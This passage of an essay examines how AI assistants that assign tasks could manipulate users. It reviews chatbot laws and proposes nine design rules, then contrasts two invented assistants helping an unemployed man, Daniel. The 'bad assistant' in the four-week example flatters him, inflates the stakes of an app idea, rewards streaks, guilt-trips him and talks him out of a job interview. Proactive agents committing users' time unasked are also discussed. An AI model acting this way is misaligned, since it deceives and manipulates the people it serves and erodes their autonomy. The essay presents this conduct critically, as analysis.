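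A driver who takes one more trip to reach a round number hardly suffers significant harm, but Allan Brooks probably did. His lawyers would still have to show that flattery a model picked up in training counts as purposefully manipulative, and it is far from certain that it does. The second ban may be more useful for people looking for work, since unemployment is part of someone's economic situation, but that ban does not list loneliness.

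New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. A companion chatbot must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. The company also needs a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and requires a similar procedure, plus a notice that the chatbot is an AI if people could mistake it for a person. The chatbot must also remind users every three hours to take a break, but only if the company knows they are minors. An early draft of SB 243 would have banned companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed the ban.

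China's internet regulator went further in draft rules from December 2025, and a final version appears to have taken effect in July 2026. The draft bars companies from designing chatbots to replace people's social lives or make people dependent. It also requires companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let users leave easily, and intervene when users show signs of addiction or extreme distress.

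These laws regulate a chatbot's relationship with its user and the length of their conversations, but not the work it assigns. A chatbot could remind its user every three hours that it is a machine and then assign another evening of tasks. The Platform Work Directive regulates how tasks are assigned, but it covers only paid work on platforms.

### Nine proposed rules

The rules below turn the four questions about goals, gains, truth and refusal into instructions for an assistant. "Tested" means researchers have run an experiment, or something close to one, on a similar idea in another setting. None of these studies compared an assistant that follows the rule when assigning work with one that breaks it.

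| Rule | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start from the user's stated goals | Goals that the assistant supplied | Tested in a company workshop |
| 2. Say who benefits | Hidden interests | Reasoned only |
| 3. Claim no more importance than the evidence supports | False beliefs about the stakes | Partly tested |
| 4. Explain each task | Work whose purpose the user can't judge | Tested in a laboratory |
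| 5. Make refusing and pausing free of penalty or guilt | Staying out of duty or fear | Tested, but only over minutes |
| 6. Avoid streaks and scores the user did not choose | Caring about the number instead of the work | Tested in a factory and a sales team |
| 7. Send big claims to outside experts | Reassurance from the source of the claim | Reasoned from individual cases |
| 8. Protect time with other people | Isolation and the loss of outside opinions | Reasoned from correlations |
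| 9. Hand planning back over time | Losing practice in making decisions | Reasoned, with a related test in schools |

### Goals, interests and importance

Under the first rule, the assistant asks what the user wants to achieve, records the answer in the user's own words, and marks any suggestion that goes beyond it as its own idea. The closest test of this rule is the "Discover Your Purpose" workshop, and the drawback is probably similar in that some people will quit the project and perhaps stop using the assistant. The rule is also awkward for people who ask for direction because they have no goal. An assistant could offer them two or three things to try for an evening each, then ask which they would do again.

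An assistant should ask people how they want to spend their time, because this is part of their goals and models differ widely in how much weight they give it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had 800 people and 21 language models play managers who assigned projects either to an AI or to a human worker. The managers knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project, rated out of 100.

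In the first experiment, with 200 people, about 35 points of enjoyment made up for the human's accuracy being 10 points lower. People gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one. Of the 21 models, 13 traded accuracy against enjoyment at a significantly different rate from people, with eight giving enjoyment less weight and five giving it more.

The other 600 people did the same task with projects labelled low, medium or high stakes. To make up for a loss of 10 points of accuracy, they needed about 30 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 40 at medium and 61 at high. The label had a much stronger effect on most of the models. At high stakes, 11 of them would in effect have chosen the more accurate worker no matter how much the human enjoyed the job.

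This is another reason for the third rule. An assistant that shares a project with its user also has to decide which parts to do itself. Once the conversation describes the project as vital to humanity, the model may stop considering whether the user enjoys their part. This is an inference, since Collins and colleagues supplied the labels themselves and the workers were imaginary. Enjoying a task is also different from finding it meaningful.

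The main evidence for the third rule is that exaggerating a task's importance gets people to do more, as the story about tumour cells did. No experiment shows how much harm a more modest story would have prevented. People may do less if the assistant is honest, including less of what would have been good for them.

The truth can also motivate people. In a small field experiment that Adam Grant and colleagues published in 2007, university fundraisers spent a few minutes with a student whose scholarship came from the donations. A month later, they were raising far more money than colleagues who had not met the student. An assistant could motivate people in the same way, by saying who a task will help and what the evidence is. For example, it could say "The advice centre turned away six people last week" if the centre supplied the figure, but not "You could end fuel poverty."

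The second rule covers the interests of third parties and those of the company. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user on the free plan mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. Similarly, an assistant that assigns work would tell the user when a smaller project would serve them just as well, even if the larger one would keep them subscribed.

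Merely disclosing a conflict of interest may do more harm than good. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An assistant therefore needs to avoid acting on a conflict of interest as well as disclose it.

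### How to give someone a task

A useful explanation of a task covers its purpose, who will use the result, roughly how long it will take and what happens if nobody does it. Edward Deci and colleagues tested explanations in 1994 with a very dull task, watching a screen for dots of light. They varied whether people heard a reason for doing it, whether the experimenter acknowledged that it might be boring, and whether the wording stressed choice or control. People who had more of these supports were more likely to carry on in their own time. When people with little support carried on, they seemed to do so from inner pressure rather than because they valued or enjoyed the task. This suggests that explaining an obligatory task can lead a person to adopt it as their own.

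Herrmann (2026) similarly argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that people need to see what they and others have already achieved and what they could do next. The argument draws on established principles of work design, not a new experiment. Explanations give users more to read, so an assistant might explain a new kind of task fully and a repeated one in a phrase.

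People are free to refuse work only if refusing doesn't leave them worse off. An assistant that follows the fifth rule accepts "no" without asking for a reason, does not keep the interesting tasks for people who say yes, and sends nothing during a pause. The evidence comes from the experiments on companion apps, where people who got a neutral reply to their goodbye mostly left. Under this rule, some users will abandon projects that a little pressure would have helped them finish, and some of them will regret it.

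The harm from streaks and scores depends on the work, as the trouser and jacket lines showed. A counter might help a user who has to sort 2,000 old photographs, but it might not help a novelist. Users who add a counter should be able to remove it just as easily.

What workers want from AI fits these rules fairly well. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have when it helps with 171 computer tasks. Workers wanted it to be straightforward, tolerant and practical, whereas developers aimed to make it polite, strict and imaginative. Workers often saw the developers' choices as friction or rigidity rather than help. Many of these developers were software or IT staff who use AI heavily, so they may not represent the people who design the major assistants. The survey also covered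 only AI that helps with tasks, and people might want different traits in AI that assigns them.

### Experts, friends and handing back the plan

The seventh rule applies to claims big enough that the user might spend serious money on them, announce them publicly, give up a job or contact the authorities. When a claim is that big, the assistant should stop building on it and help the user test it. The assistant could draft a neutral question that doesn't reveal which answer the user hopes for, and list the strongest reasons to think the claim is wrong. The case for this rule is based on the experiences of a handful of people, including Joe Alary, who learned that his files contained nothing useful only when he hired programmers.

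Most of the burden falls on experts. Brooks alone wrote to dozens of researchers, and few professors can review theories from thousands of strangers. The assistant should suggest easier checks first, such as asking on a forum, asking a local teacher or doing a calculation with a known answer. If the claim passes none of them, the assistant can tell the user that it is not yet worth an expert's time.

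Time with other people matters partly because friends notice when something has gone wrong. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. A rule protecting time with others can also be intrusive, since some adults like being alone and don't want software to tell them to call their family. Under a more modest rule, the assistant would always ask before scheduling work over a social plan, and would point out when such plans have disappeared.

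The ninth rule concerns who does the planning. Herrmann considers a task well designed when the worker does all of it, including preparation, planning and checking, and warns against leaving people only the marginal parts. Ranjit and colleagues' findings suggest that this could easily happen. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and those least exposed with relationships and meeting people. Exposure is estimated from patents and does not mean that an AI has already taken over the task. If an assistant does whatever it is good at, users may lose the parts of their work they like best.

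In a school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand Turkish pupils practised mathematics, some of them with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. These pupils did much better in practice than pupils without any AI, but 17% worse in an exam that everybody took unaided. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Planning a week differs from learning mathematics, but the result is a reason for an assistant to move from making the plan to commenting on the user's own. People who simply want a plan will find this annoying, and they can reasonably decline.

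### Four weeks with two assistants

Daniel, an invented example, is 46 and two months ago lost his job planning deliveries for a warehouse. He tells an assistant that he needs some direction and mentions that he has been helping neighbours understand their energy bills.

In the first week, the badly designed assistant makes a sensible plan of four job applications, some exercise, and lunch with a former colleague. It adds that his knack for energy bills could become a service that transforms millions of lives. In the second week, it tells him that very few people could have come up with his idea and congratulates him on a nine-day streak, and he cancels the lunch to protect the streak.

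By week three, Daniel is designing an app. The assistant suggests that he spend 600 on software and a logo, and when he complains that he is tired, it reminds him that families are sitting in cold homes. In week four, a firm offers him an interview for a temporary job. The assistant asks whether he really wants to lose momentum now, and he doesn't go. Nobody has used the app yet, and only the assistant has given him an opinion on it.

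The well-designed assistant first asks what he wants to be different in a month. He says he wants a job by the autumn and has enough savings to last until then, and admits that he most misses being useful to people. The assistant proposes the same applications, exercise and lunch, and asks whether he would like to do anything with the energy bills. When he says he might build an app, it replies that it doesn't know whether anybody needs one, but that the local advice centre probably knows.

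In week two he asks the centre, which already has an app but is short of volunteers on Thursdays, so he starts volunteering then. In week three he does nothing for two days, and the assistant doesn't mention it. It then suggests that he draft the next plan himself, and its only comment on his draft is that he has left no time to prepare for an interview. In week four he writes the plan alone. He still has no job when the agreed month ends, and the assistant asks whether he wants to continue, change something or stop.

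| | Bad assistant, week 1 | Bad assistant, week 4 | Good assistant, week 1 | Good assistant, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks Daniel proposed | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Tasks the assistant proposed | 6 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Of those, tasks he refused | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of tasks he originated | 40% | 7% | 40% | 75% |
| Refusal rate | 33% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| Job applications | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Hours with other people | 9 | 2 | 9 | 12 |

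The figures for week one are identical, so anyone who looked only at that week would see little difference between the assistants. Daniel might have rated the bad one higher at the end of the month, because it made him feel that he was changing the world while the other sent him to a draughty office on Thursdays. The bad assistant could have been right, since some people in his position do start successful companies. The problem was that he skipped the interview with no way to tell whether he was one of them.

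### Agents that start tasks unasked

Daniel at least started the conversation himself. An assistant could only have suggested that he volunteer, whereas a proactive agent can start a task without being asked. It might, for instance, read his email, notice the advice centre's appeal for volunteers and offer the centre his Thursdays. He could still refuse, but the agent would have created an obligation, and refusing would let somebody down.

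The 2025 Model Spec would forbid this. It bars the model from pursuing goals that its instructions don't state or logically require, and gives the example of a user who has a difficult relationship with a peer. The assistant may suggest what to say, but may not message the peer itself. For longer jobs, the user and the assistant must agree on a scope that covers three things:

- which sub-goals the assistant may pursue
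- which side effects are acceptable, such as time or money spent
- when it must stop and ask

The scope also needs a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant does nothing until the user confirms a new one. The assistant may not go outside the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

This would be a good basis for assigned work, with one addition. The suggested record of a scope has fields for the maximum cost and the latest time, but none for the hours of work the agent may create for its user. Daniel could set a limit of, say, three hours a week and require the agent to ask before it promises his time to anyone. He could also choose one time of day for its suggestions, which would stop it from picking the moments when he is least likely to refuse.

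The rules protect an agent's user much more than they protect the people the agent hires. The 2025 Spec requires third parties to work within the user's scope and obey requests to stop, which keeps the job under control but doesn't let those people know what it is for. Under the fourth rule, the photographer in the restaurant example would have learned that the picture was for a review, and might have asked who had eaten there.

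OpenAI may also have slightly weakened its protection against side effects. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule on controlling and communicating them, which used to be a root rule. According to an AI model he consulted, this changed little in practice. A reasonable case for the change is that people who want an agent to act boldly for them should be able to say so. But people can only waive a protection sensibly if they can foresee what the agent will do, and a proactive agent is useful largely because it does things they hadn't thought of.

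An assistant that always asks first gives the user more requests to answer. The 2025 Spec warns that too many requests for confirmation could train people to approve everything automatically, which would defeat the purpose of asking. An agent can avoid some of these requests by preparing work that doesn't commit anyone to anything. It could draft the email to the advice centre, leave it unsent, and delete the draft after a week if Daniel shows no interest.

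### Measurements that would reveal a problem

Companies can already check individual conversations for signs of trouble. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic's summary of a study by Sharma and colleagues, reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing over time. But rating conversations one at a time would probably miss much of what happened to Daniel, because no single reply tells him to give up looking for a job. Users' approval is also an unreliable measure, since people in the same study tended to like conversations that put them at risk. Three measurements over several weeks would show more.

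A steady fall in the share of tasks the user originated suggests that the assistant is taking over the agenda. But it can be hard to decide who originated a task. By week three, Daniel himself might propose working on the app's logo, although the app grew out of the assistant's remark about millions of lives. A stricter count would credit him only with tasks that serve a goal he stated before the assistant suggested anything like it. Even then, a low share can be harmless, since someone training for a marathon may want a coach to choose every run.

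A refusal rate near zero could mean that the assistant suggests excellent tasks or that users find it hard to say no. A company could distinguish the two by reminding a random half of users that they can skip any task without consequences. If users refuse 3% of tasks without the reminder and 12% with it, then users who weren't reminded accepted about 9% of tasks only because refusing felt difficult. If the reminder makes no difference, the low rate is probably a good sign, although people who feel strongly bound to a mission may ignore the reminder.

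**What users choose after the assistant is withdrawn** is the most informative of the three. Suppose 400 people who have each worked on a project for two months agree to a trial. The company pauses the assistant for a random 200 of them for two weeks and uses the other 200 for comparison, since some people would drop their projects in that time anyway. If 150 people in the comparison group continue but only 90 in the paused group do, then 30% of users were continuing only because the assistant was there.

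That 30% does not show undue influence, because people also exercise less when their trainer is on holiday. The researchers would have to ask those who stopped whether they missed the work or felt relieved, and check whether they resumed it when the assistant returned. They should also look at what people did with the time. The pause also has risks. People who lost a companion were distressed, so participants would need advance notice and a way to end the pause early.

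All three measurements reduce privacy because they require a company to follow people for weeks and know a lot about what they do. A company could limit this by calculating the figures on the user's own device and showing them only to the user. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. A similar page could have shown Daniel that he had stopped applying for jobs and was seeing almost nobody. He might have ignored it, but it would have been the first information in weeks that came without encouragement to continue.

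### The case for a stricter boss

Many people want the kind of pressure these rules restrict. They hire trainers who shout at them, join writing groups that fine latecomers, and ask friends to make them feel guilty if they start smoking again. A person who has been unemployed for a year may have had more than enough freedom, and an assistant that keeps asking what they want could feel like another rejection.

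Research gives some support to imposed deadlines. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) paid students to proofread three texts. Those who had to hand in one text a week found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines, then those who could hand in everything at the end. So people know they need structure and will impose it on themselves, but not always enough. An assistant that insists on waiting for the user's own plan could leave them worse off than one that sets a date.

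Some of the rules should be defaults that users can change, much as in the Model Spec. Users should be able to ask for a streak, a daily plan or a stern tone, leave the planning to the assistant, or keep weekends for work instead of friends. These choices could lapse after a month unless the user renews them, because someone who asked for a strict coach in January may not want one in March. The assistant must not make renewal another test of loyalty.

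The assistant should be required to tell users the truth about how important the work is and who benefits from it, since nobody can decide well how hard to work based on false information. Users should also always remain free to stop. They can ask the assistant to object when they try to quit, or to hold them to a cooling-off day. But it should not invent people who will suffer if they leave, and it should let them quit once the day is over.

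The drawback of this compromise is that some people would achieve more with an assistant that exaggerated a little, and they would be grateful for it. But the same exaggeration would reach every other user, and the company can't tell in advance who will finish a good novel and who will turn down an interview.
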